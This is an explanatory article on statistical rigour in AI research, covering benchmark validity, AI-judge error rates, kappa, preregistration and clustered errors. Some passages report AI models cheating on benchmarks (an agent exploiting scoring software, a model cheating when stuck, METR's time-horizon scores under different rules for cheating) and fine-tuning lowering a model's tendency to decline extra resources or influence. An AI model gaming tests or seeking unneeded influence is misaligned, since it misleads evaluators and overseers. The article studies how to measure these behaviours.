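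Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. A circuit could pass this test and still depend on the templates in its dataset, because resampling adds no new templates.

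## How are benchmarks and AI judges validated?

Many AI studies end by measuring a model's behavior with a benchmark or an AI judge. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and an AI judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. Both are measuring instruments, like probes. If the researcher with the formal and casual prompts wanted to know which kind leads a model to deceive users more often, she would first need a way to decide which replies are deceptive, and any errors in those decisions would carry over into her p-value.

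### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A keyword search of 46,114 papers published up to 2024 left 2,189, which a language model narrowed to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they measured. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of all the benchmarks, 53.4% included evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

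Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Control for other abilities that the task requires, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items private.
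6. Report uncertainty and compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

Only the sixth recommendation is about statistics, and following it alone would add error bars to a score without establishing what the score measures. The third recommendation is easy to overlook. For example, students sit the AIME maths exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

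These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are very influential.

### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford co-wrote two papers that apply the methods of psychological testing to AI benchmarks. TecnoAndroid, an Italian news site, reports that both are due to appear at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

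Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four that were sensitive to output format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the model rankings the two produced.

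If the benchmarks were valid and the concepts distinct, rankings should correlate strongly within a concept and less strongly between concepts. Correlations between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were about as strong as those within each group. Correlations among benchmarks for bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content were often near or below zero.

Neither result proves that the benchmarks are bad. Some models are better than others at almost everything, which makes any two capability benchmarks correlate, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for this. They also point out that a safety concept may have several parts that need not correlate.

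The effect of the scoring method is harder to explain away. The similarity between two benchmarks' rankings depended more on whether they shared a score format than on whether they shared a concept. When Desai and colleagues classified benchmarks only by whether they used an AI judge, a match on this feature strongly predicted similar rankings, while sharing a concept no longer did. The schoolchildren's courtesy ratings similarly reflected mostly the rating method.

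It may also explain an apparent conflict between the two Stanford papers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others, and concluded that safety is mostly one-dimensional. But this result came from a single benchmark, where every prompt had the same format and the same judge. The pattern was weaker in a second dataset.

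Desai and colleagues also tested individual benchmarks. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may hold a stereotype or may just reason badly. According to TecnoAndroid, Koyejo adds that a biased model could pass by recognising that this is a trick question.

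BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Earlier research had suggested this hypothesis, so the test is fairly convincing. A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more with knowledge than with bias (p = 0.002). But Desai and colleagues chose that hypothesis after seeing the correlations and tested it on the same data, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

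### Auditing individual items

A benchmark can have a clear definition and still contain faulty questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of answers. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages that try to get a model to produce harmful content. They modelled the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

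P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼ_L) − (βᵢ + γ_L + τᵢ_L)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The first pair of terms is the model's general safety, θ, and an adjustment for how it does in that language, δ. The remaining three are the prompt's difficulty in English, β, the language's overall difficulty, γ, and whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language, τ. The factor α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

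An item with a high τ is worth checking by hand. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked the translations of the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ values and found six severe mistranslations. One had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so the models' answers to it don't show how they respond to requests for help with theft. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, so mistranslation explains some outliers but not the general pattern. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation significantly changed the difficulty of a third to a half of the items in the benchmarks it studied.

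Some of the original prompts were faulty too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. Native speakers pointed out one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, where refusing to answer would count as safe behaviour.

Item audits have also found faults in some of the best-known capability benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | What the audit found |
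|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | Flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software problems | Faults in about 30% of 731 tasks |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | Errors in 42% of problems |

OpenAI published the two SWE-bench audits in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June of that year.

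The 59.4% applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. The newsletter post *BYOB* explains that these were problems OpenAI's best model couldn't consistently solve, which is where one would expect to find flawed tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty. That is still enough to distort comparisons between leading models, which differ mainly on the problems that some of them fail.

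The flawed tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that three leading models had been trained on solutions to the problems and could reproduce details of the original fixes that were not in the problem descriptions. These two faults can reinforce each other, because a test that accepts only the original fix passes a model that has memorized it and fails a model that solves the problem another way.

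Finding such faults requires the result for every item, because an overall score can't show which items give unusual results. For this reason, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs item-level data.

Even when a benchmark's items are sound, its scores depend on the test setup as well as the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a science test, the same open model scored around 80% through some companies' servers and below 40% through others. A comparison between two models should therefore hold the scaffold and server provider fixed, or vary them deliberately to see whether the ranking changes.

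### How should cheating count?

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring software. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to do only this. It scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last without solving any tasks. Such an agent is a good negative control for a benchmark because it should score zero.

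When ordinary models cheat, the researcher has to decide how to score the affected runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success.

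Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping those runs overrates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, and Buntz reports that Anthropic documented a model doing this. The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone who wants to know how much useful work a model can do unsupervised should probably count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what a model might achieve by any means needs a separate measure of cheating.

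A confidence interval calculated under a single rule leaves out this uncertainty, which here is more than twentyfold. It is therefore best to choose the rule before seeing the scores and to report the results under the other rules too.

### Checking a judge against people

Open-ended outputs often have no answer key, so researchers use an AI judge. The basic check is to have people label some of the same outputs and compare their labels with the judge's. The labelers should not know the judge's verdict or which model and condition produced each output. At least two people should label each output independently, because if they often disagree, the category may be too vague for any judge to apply.

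Researchers then measure the judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of clean cases it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the judge's errors are missed cases and how many are false positives.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge flags 67 of 1,000 outputs, and people check all 67 and find 18 real cases. They also check 100 of the 933 unflagged outputs and find no misses. The rate of misses among unflagged outputs could still be as high as 3%, or about 28 cases. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

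To estimate how often a judge catches misbehaviour, researchers can write it into otherwise clean transcripts, mix these with untouched ones, and count how many of the altered transcripts the judge flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its sensitivity on planted cases is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 94%. Natural cases may be subtler than planted ones, as with mechanisms planted in networks, so the planted cases should vary in how obvious they are.

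Comparing several AI judges is cheaper, but they can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only indirect evidence that they are right. This also applies to the judges that filtered Klein's edited texts.

### Why kappa can be near zero when judges agree

Researchers often summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

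Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two judges kept their overall flagging rates but chose which cases to flag independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges each flag 5 of 1,000 outputs for misbehaviour, with no overlap. They agree on 990 outputs, or 99%. But two judges who each flagged 5 outputs at random would on average agree about as often, so kappa is about zero. Kappa is more informative here than the 99%, because the judges did not agree on any case of misbehaviour.

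Kappa can also be low for a judge that is fairly good. The next table compares an AI judge's labels with the correct ones. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95 in every row, and only the frequency of the misbehaviour changes.

| Share of outputs with misbehaviour | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 91.6% | 0.40 |
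| 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.03 |

Statisticians call it the kappa paradox when a judge agrees with human labels on most outputs but still has a low kappa. When nearly every output is clean, chance agreement is already so high that a few false positives can lower kappa sharply. A kappa from a balanced validation set therefore doesn't carry over to a setting where misbehaviour is rare. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on frequency in this way, so researchers should report them, along with the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

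Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with two human raters on whether 300 responses were safe. The judge agreed with the raters on 93.2% to 96.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. That is good agreement, although both raters were authors of the paper and relied on Google Translate for some languages. But the judge and the raters disagreed on 3% to 7% of responses, while overall failure rates were only 2.3% to 4.4% for the Claude models and about 3% for DeepSeek. Errors by the judge could easily account for differences between models with failure rates this low.

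Larger differences are less likely to be due to judge errors. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed the labels by reading 300 prompts and responses from models that were least safe in English. The judge's error rates in each language still matter more than its overall agreement with the raters. Agreement was higher in English (kappa = 0.959) than across all languages, so either the judge or the raters may have made more mistakes in the other languages.

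### A false difference between two models

Error rates that differ between groups can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 2% of cases, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 evaluates 2,000 cases from each. Model B's writing style triggers more false positives, so the false-positive rate is 5% for A and 10% for B. The judge would be expected to flag 134 cases from A and 232 from B, even though both models misbehave equally often.

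| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 40 | 40 |
| Real cases flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Clean cases flagged | 98 | 196 |
| Observed rate | 134 of 2,000 (6.7%) | 232 of 2,000 (11.6%) |

The two models misbehave equally often, but the observed difference of 4.9 percentage points has a standard error of 0.91, which gives z ≈ 5.4 and a p-value below one in ten million.

False positives affect the observed rate far more than misses do here, because there are 49 clean cases for every real one. If the judge's sensitivity for model A fell from 0.90 to 0.60, the observed rate would drop only from 6.7% to 6.1%.

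Someone who knows the judge's error rates can undo their effect. If π is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the judge will flag a share

q = πs + (1 − π)f

of the cases. Solving for π gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

This is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02 for model A and (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02 for model B, so the difference between the models disappears.

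The formula assumes that the judge flags real cases more often than clean ones. It also assumes that the human labels used to estimate s and f are correct and come from cases like those in the study, and that the judge's version and instructions are the same for both. Most importantly, researchers must estimate the error rates separately for each model or condition. If they pooled the labels here and used a false-positive rate of 7.5% for both models, the corrected rates would be −1.0% and 5.0%. The false difference between the models would grow from 4.9 to 5.9 percentage points, and the only sign of the error would be the negative rate, which is impossible.

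The corrected estimate can also be much less precise than the original. If people had labelled 200 of model A's clean outputs to estimate the 5%, the sampling error in that figure alone would add about 3.5 percentage points on either side of the corrected 2%. Only more human labels would reduce this error, not more judged outputs. An analysis that treats s and f as known exactly will therefore produce intervals that are too narrow.

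### Asking a model to rate itself

Some researchers ask the model to rate its own state instead of using an outside judge. Anthropic, for example, asks models to rate their sentiment on a numeric scale in its welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what these ratings measure by comparing them with probes.

They used eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each. They trained probes for four states they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 in a separate question, and kept the questions and answers out of the conversation so that they couldn't affect later ratings or turns. They read the probe over the reply before the question, and again just before the model gave its rating.

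Someone who asks for a rating normally wants to know about the state before the question. But a change of one standard deviation in the probe score before the question was associated with a change of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the probe score after the question.

Asking about feelings moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. Asking about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the shift did not depend on the question being about feelings.

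Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use these directions when they produce a rating. But the ratings are barely specific to the state in the question. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and choosing among the four probes at random would give 8. A control that shuffled the probes suggests that ratings do favor the right probe, but only slightly (p = 0.013). Larger models were no better at this, or at tracking the state before the question.

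These results depend on the probes being valid. Martorell and Bianchi used an AI judge to check that steering along each probe changed the models' replies in the intended way. They also checked that almost every probe responded when they told a model to act happy or bored. These checks suggest that the probes measure the emotion a reply expresses, which may differ from any internal state. The probe reading after the question comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. They asked about each state with only one wording, and another wording might have given a different result. But even if the probes measure only expressed emotion, a rating that barely tracks the tone of the model's previous reply is poor evidence of the model's state before the question.

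## When should hypothesis testing begin, and what must the test account for?

Hypothesis testing should begin only after the tool has passed checks that the researcher wrote down in advance. The test should use data that was not used to build or check the tool. Every earlier step involves choices, and a researcher who makes them while watching the result can bias the study towards the answer she hopes for.

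### The order of work

1. Collect pilot data and use them freely to debug the setup, build the tool and estimate how noisy the scores are.
2. Write down which checks the data and the tool must pass, and what counts as passing.
3. Run those checks on examples that the tool has not seen.
4. Freeze the tool and the analysis plan. For a probe, this means fixing its weights, the layer, the prompt template, the code, the exclusion rules, the sample size and the test.
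5. Collect fresh data, or open a set that somebody sealed at the start. Repeat the raw-data checks before comparing outcomes between conditions.
6. Run the planned test once, and label every other analysis exploratory.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) followed much of this order to test whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, changes a model's general tendencies. In a pilot of seven tendencies, two shifted clearly. Because Kaplan had picked those two after seeing the results, the main study used new questions for both. One of the two was the tendency to decline resources or influence that the task doesn't require. Training on harmful medical advice lowered the rate of declining by about 18 percentage points in the pilot, but by only 12 on the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal, because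 when a tendency is picked for its large shift in one sample, part of that shift is probably due to chance.

Kaplan also put every question to each model twice and compared the two sets of answers, whose true difference is zero. On the questions about resources and influence, the 95% intervals excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, the 5% expected by chance. This supports the study's estimate of random noise.

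### Pass criteria and failed checks

The researcher who compares formal with casual prompts might decide that the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.2 standard deviations of the probe's score. Her criteria could then look like this (the numbers are invented, and scores are in standard deviations):

| Check | The tool passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact text that reaches the model | 100 randomly chosen prompts contain no template errors |
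| Text baseline with the same training data | The probe's AUROC on new templates is at least 0.10 higher |
| Casual prompts padded with neutral sentences | The 90% interval for the change in score lies within ±0.05 |
| Prompts that plainly announce a test | They score at least 1 higher than casual prompts on average |
| Probes trained on differently worded prompts | Their scores correlate at 0.8 or more |

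How much measurement error is acceptable depends on what the tool will be used for. If padding shifts the measurement by 0.05, that is tolerable when testing for a difference of 0.2 but too large when testing for a difference of 0.05.

When a check fails, a researcher can repair the tool, narrow the claim or stop. If padding raises the scores, she can balance prompt length in the training data, retrain the probe and rerun every check, because a repair can break something that used to work. If the probe detects format, she can claim only that formal prompts resemble benchmark questions in the model's activations. If it misses prompts explicitly labeled as tests, she should stop and report the failure.

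Each repair and retest also gives a bad tool another chance to pass by luck. If a useless probe had a 10% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. The researcher should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance, use new examples for each attempt and report every result.

### The case against looking first

Inspecting data before testing lets a researcher make choices that favour her hypothesis, perhaps without realising it. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that such choices can support even an impossible conclusion. They played 20 students either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or a control song. After adjusting for fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than those who heard the control song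 (p = 0.040). Simmons and colleagues then simulated studies with no real effect, in which the researcher reports a finding if any of several reasonable analyses is significant.

| Choice the researcher leaves open | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after the first 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
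| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Among other freedoms, researchers can decide afterwards whether early data were a pilot or part of the experiment. Anyone who runs a pilot should therefore label it as one beforehand.

A researcher can have this problem even if she runs only one test, because a p-value depends on what she would have done with different data (Gelman and Loken, 2013, *The garden of forking paths*). One of Gelman and Loken's examples involves a validation check. A study of men's arm circumference and their support for economic redistribution found no significant interaction with social class in its US sample. Two survey questions correlated poorly with the rest, and when the researchers removed them, the interaction became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that removing them may have made perfect sense, but if the full survey had given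 a significant result, perhaps the researchers would have kept both questions.

Researchers can also choose a validation check because the tool will pass it. Psychologists often require a questionnaire to have a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently its questions agree, of at least .70. Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues examined three large collections of published values, one with more than 89,000, in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* (2025). They found more values at .70 than justifiable practices could explain. Requiring an AUROC of 0.90 would similarly tempt researchers to try new training sets until a probe reaches it. Hussey and colleagues suggest preregistering the measurement strategy, which would mean publishing the chosen checks and thresholds in advance.

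### Blinding, sealed data and preregistration

As with the raw-data checks, the researcher can do most of her other checks without seeing how scores differ between conditions. Knowing those differences would let her steer the result.

Physicists have long used a formal version of this called blind analysis, and MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) proposed it for other sciences. Researchers complete every analytical decision and debug every program before they see the relevant results, according to their definition, which Christensen quotes in a blog post. *Flexible Yet Fair* describes a version with two people, in which a data manager disguises the data and reveals the outcome only after an analyst has settled the plan. Unlike someone who has preregistered a detailed plan, a blinded analyst can adapt to an unforeseen fault.

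In the prompt study, the data manager could shuffle the labels "formal" and "casual" before passing on the scores. Hiding the labels from someone who reads the prompts wouldn't work, because the wording shows which prompts are formal.

A sealed test set gives stronger protection, but it works only once. If the researcher opens it, dislikes the result and changes an exclusion rule, the set becomes pilot data and she needs a new one. She should also log every change, with the date, the reason and whether she had seen outcomes. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. The log also helps her meet requirements that Simmons and colleagues set for authors, such as listing every measure and condition and reporting the results with any excluded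 observations put back.

Searching through data is sometimes harmless. Mayo, in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), compares this kind of search to checking a DNA database for a match to a known criminal. The crime certainly happened, and the search uses a reliable procedure to find its source. Searching the logs for the cause of 40 blank answers is similar, because the answers are known to be blank. But searching 40 subgroups for a significant difference can mislead, because the difference may not exist.

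Even with these safeguards, the researcher still decides which prompts count as tests, which nuisances to look for and how large a difference matters, and the pilot may have shown her which options favour her hypothesis. She can also abandon a study without reporting it if the pilot disappoints her. Freezing the plan can lock in a bad choice, such as relying on a single wording when results vary across prompts. It helps to run the final analysis under several defensible versions of these choices and report all the results.

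### Choosing among layers

A model with 32 layers offers 32 chances to find a difference. If there were no effect and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower, and Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/32 = 0.0016 is stricter than necessary. A permutation test takes the correlations into account:

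1. Compute z for the difference between formal and casual prompts at every layer, and record the largest absolute value.
2. Shuffle the condition labels among the prompts, using the same shuffle for all layers.
3. Recompute z at every layer and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for B shuffles, and calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles whose maximum is at least the observed one) / (B + 1).

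If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the observed maximum, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. To be significant at 0.05, the maximum must reach about 3.16 if the 32 layers are independent, but only 1.96 if they all give identical scores. The shuffles show where the threshold lies between these values.

The shuffling has to cover every step that used the labels. Here the probes are already frozen, so she shuffles only the condition labels. To test whether a concept is decodable at the best layer, she would have to shuffle the probes' training labels and retrain the probes at every layer for each shuffle. Neither version corrects for a systematic error such as the length effect, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and condition.

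Neuroscientists face the same problem when they choose among brain regions. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They found circular analyses in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008.

A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, shows how the error arises. The simulated brain region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Choosing voxels that respond more to A than to D tends to select those where noise raised the response to A, so the response to A also appears to exceed the response to B (p < 0.01). Choosing the voxels using independent data removes this false difference.

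Choosing the layer with the largest difference and reporting its uncorrected p-value is the same mistake. Kaplan avoided it by fixing one layer per model before measuring. The researcher could also pick the layer on pilot data and test only that layer on fresh data, without correcting for the other 31. Selecting a layer on the same data is safe only if the selection doesn't use the relationship under test. For example, she could choose the layer where scores are most consistent across rewordings, without using the labels "formal" and "casual".

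### Why a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence

A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and as large as expected. In that case, only 26% of significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and 39% should fall below 0.001. If there is no effect, 80% of significant p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is only about 2.7 times as likely if the effect is real as if there is none. A paper whose significant results mostly fall between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore more likely to reflect luck or selection. In replication attempts in psychology, main effects with p ≤ 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, while those with p between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated only 28% of the time.

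More data is usually easy to collect in interpretability research, so there is rarely a good reason to settle for p = 0.03. But adding prompts until the result becomes significant makes false positives more likely. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and retests after each new one, up to 50, and found a false effect 22% of the time. It is safer to collect a new sample of a planned size and test only that sample.

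Unexpectedly tiny p-values also deserve suspicion. They may come from an artifact, or from counting related observations as independent.

### Clustered and paired data

Tokens from one response have similar activations, and prompts from one template tend to get similar scores. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found that 12% of its papers treated correlated observations as independent, and another 36% may have done so.

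Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related questions. If s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions, then

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))² ).

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster. If they mostly have the same sign, the total is large and so is the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

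Suppose each template in the prompt study produces 20 prompts, all in one condition, and the scores within a template correlate at 0.3. The standard error is then √(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 2.6 times as large as it would be if the scores were independent, so a z of 3.0 (p = 0.003) becomes 1.2 (p = 0.25).

Pairing reduces the standard error instead. If the researcher writes every request in both a formal and a casual version, she can test the average difference within pairs. The variance of that average is

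(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the paired variance is half the unpaired variance. Miller gives a reduction of one third here, which seems to be an arithmetic error. With the corrected variance, the paper's well-known recommendation of about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power would fall to about 727.

Pairing is especially useful for validation. Suppose she wants to show that padding shifts the score by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If the padded and unpadded prompts were unrelated, she would need about 2,200 of each, even if the observed shift were exactly zero. About 220 pairs would be enough if she used padded and unpadded versions of the same prompts and their scores were correlated at 0.9.

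*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models and applies it to six, which gives 15 pairwise comparisons. Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. However, the paper's real data have only 14 clusters, and clustered standard errors can be unreliable with so few. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements decades-old statistical methods for analyses of this kind.

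### Claims of no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are the same, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, the researcher first chooses the largest difference she would call negligible, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. She checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the true difference lies entirely within the range from minus the chosen value to plus the chosen value. The interval is 90% because she runs a one-sided test at 0.05 against each end of the range.

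Suppose a researcher decides to treat differences within ±0.1 standard deviations as negligible, and she observes a difference of 0.02. With 1,000 prompts per group, the 90% interval is −0.05 to 0.09, so she can call the difference negligible. With 100 per group, she can't, because the interval is −0.21 to 0.25 and extends beyond her range. The difference isn't statistically significant in either case. She has to set the range before seeing the interval, because otherwise she could choose one wide enough to contain it. Kaplan acknowledges not fixing the study's reference range of ±5 percentage points before measuring.

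An equivalence result applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. The model's rate of declining extra resources or influence differed by only 1.2 points from that of a model trained on correct advice, and the 95% interval (−3.2 to 1.4) was well within ±5. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower.

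### Carrying measurement error into the interval

An ordinary confidence interval treats the scores as correct. In Kaplan's study, an AI judge flagged one model's answers to 54% of medical questions as harmful. In a separate check, the judge flagged 77% of 200 answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones. The correction from the previous section gives an estimated harmful-answer rate of 0.54/0.77 = 70%.

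If the 54% comes from 240 independent answers, its 95% interval is 48% to 60%. Correcting that interval as if the judge's sensitivity were exactly 77% gives 62% to 78%. But the sensitivity is itself an estimate from 200 labelled answers, and including its uncertainty widens the interval to about 60% to 80%. Researchers can calculate this wider interval by resampling both the judged and the labelled answers many times, repeating the correction each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

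The researcher can apply the same method to probes by resampling the training templates, retraining the probe and recomputing the difference between conditions, so that the interval includes the uncertainty from training. However, the interval leaves out variation from anything she doesn't resample. For example, Kaplan's readings for one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and resampling questions cannot capture that difference.

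She can take the limit on systematic error from her validation checks. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts per group, the 95% interval was 0.01 to 0.19. If her checks rule out only shifts larger than 0.05 in either direction, she should widen the interval by 0.05 at each end. It becomes −0.04 to 0.24, which includes zero.

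## Does consulting a statistician improve research?

Many researchers ask a statistician for help only once they have their data. Fisher (1938), in his *Presidential Address* to the first Indian Statistical Congress, compared this to asking for a post-mortem, because the statistician "can perhaps say what the experiment died of". According to *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study*, many health research projects still have no biostatistician, or involve one too late to improve the findings.

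### What early advice can change

After data collection, a statistician can correct a standard error but can't recover information that nobody collected. Suppose the researcher who compares formal and casual prompts can afford 400 prompts per group. She could write 20 templates for each group and fill in each one 20 ways, or write 200 templates and fill in each one twice. If scores within a template correlate at 0.3, then n prompts, with m from each template, are worth only

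n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.3)

independent prompts. That is about 60 per group for the first design and 308 for the second. The smallest difference she has an 80% chance of detecting at the 0.05 level is roughly 2.8 × √(2/n_eff), which is 0.51 standard deviations for the first design and 0.23 for the second. If she writes only one template per group, no later analysis can separate the effect of formality from the quirks of those two templates.

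Other decisions are also hard to reverse:

| Decision | What advice can change beforehand | What she can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Spread the prompts over many templates | Widen the interval to allow for clustering |
| Randomisation | Choose at random which requests to write formally, and run the conditions in random order | Adjust for differences that somebody recorded |
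| Sample size | Use pilot data to work out how many templates she needs | Admit that the study could not detect small differences |
| Controls | Include padded prompts and prompts that announce a test | Run them later, if the same version of the model is still available |
| Missing data | Save every raw output and the reason any is incomplete | Calculate the range of results that the missing data allow |

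That range can be wide. If 10% of a model's replies are missing and 60% of the rest are deceptive, the true deception rate could be from 54% to 64%.

### Papers with and without a statistician

Nearly all the evidence on whether statisticians improve research comes from medicine, where people have complained about poor statistics for decades. *Misuse of statistical methods* (Gore, Jones and Rytter, 1977) found statistical errors in 32 of 62 reports from 13 consecutive issues of the *British Medical Journal*. The errors included fairly serious faults in 18 reports, but only five reports made an unsupportable claim in their summaries. *Statistical reviewing for medical journals* (Altman, 1998) attributes such errors to researchers who analyse their own data without understanding the methods, and to reviewers who generally know no more than the researchers do.

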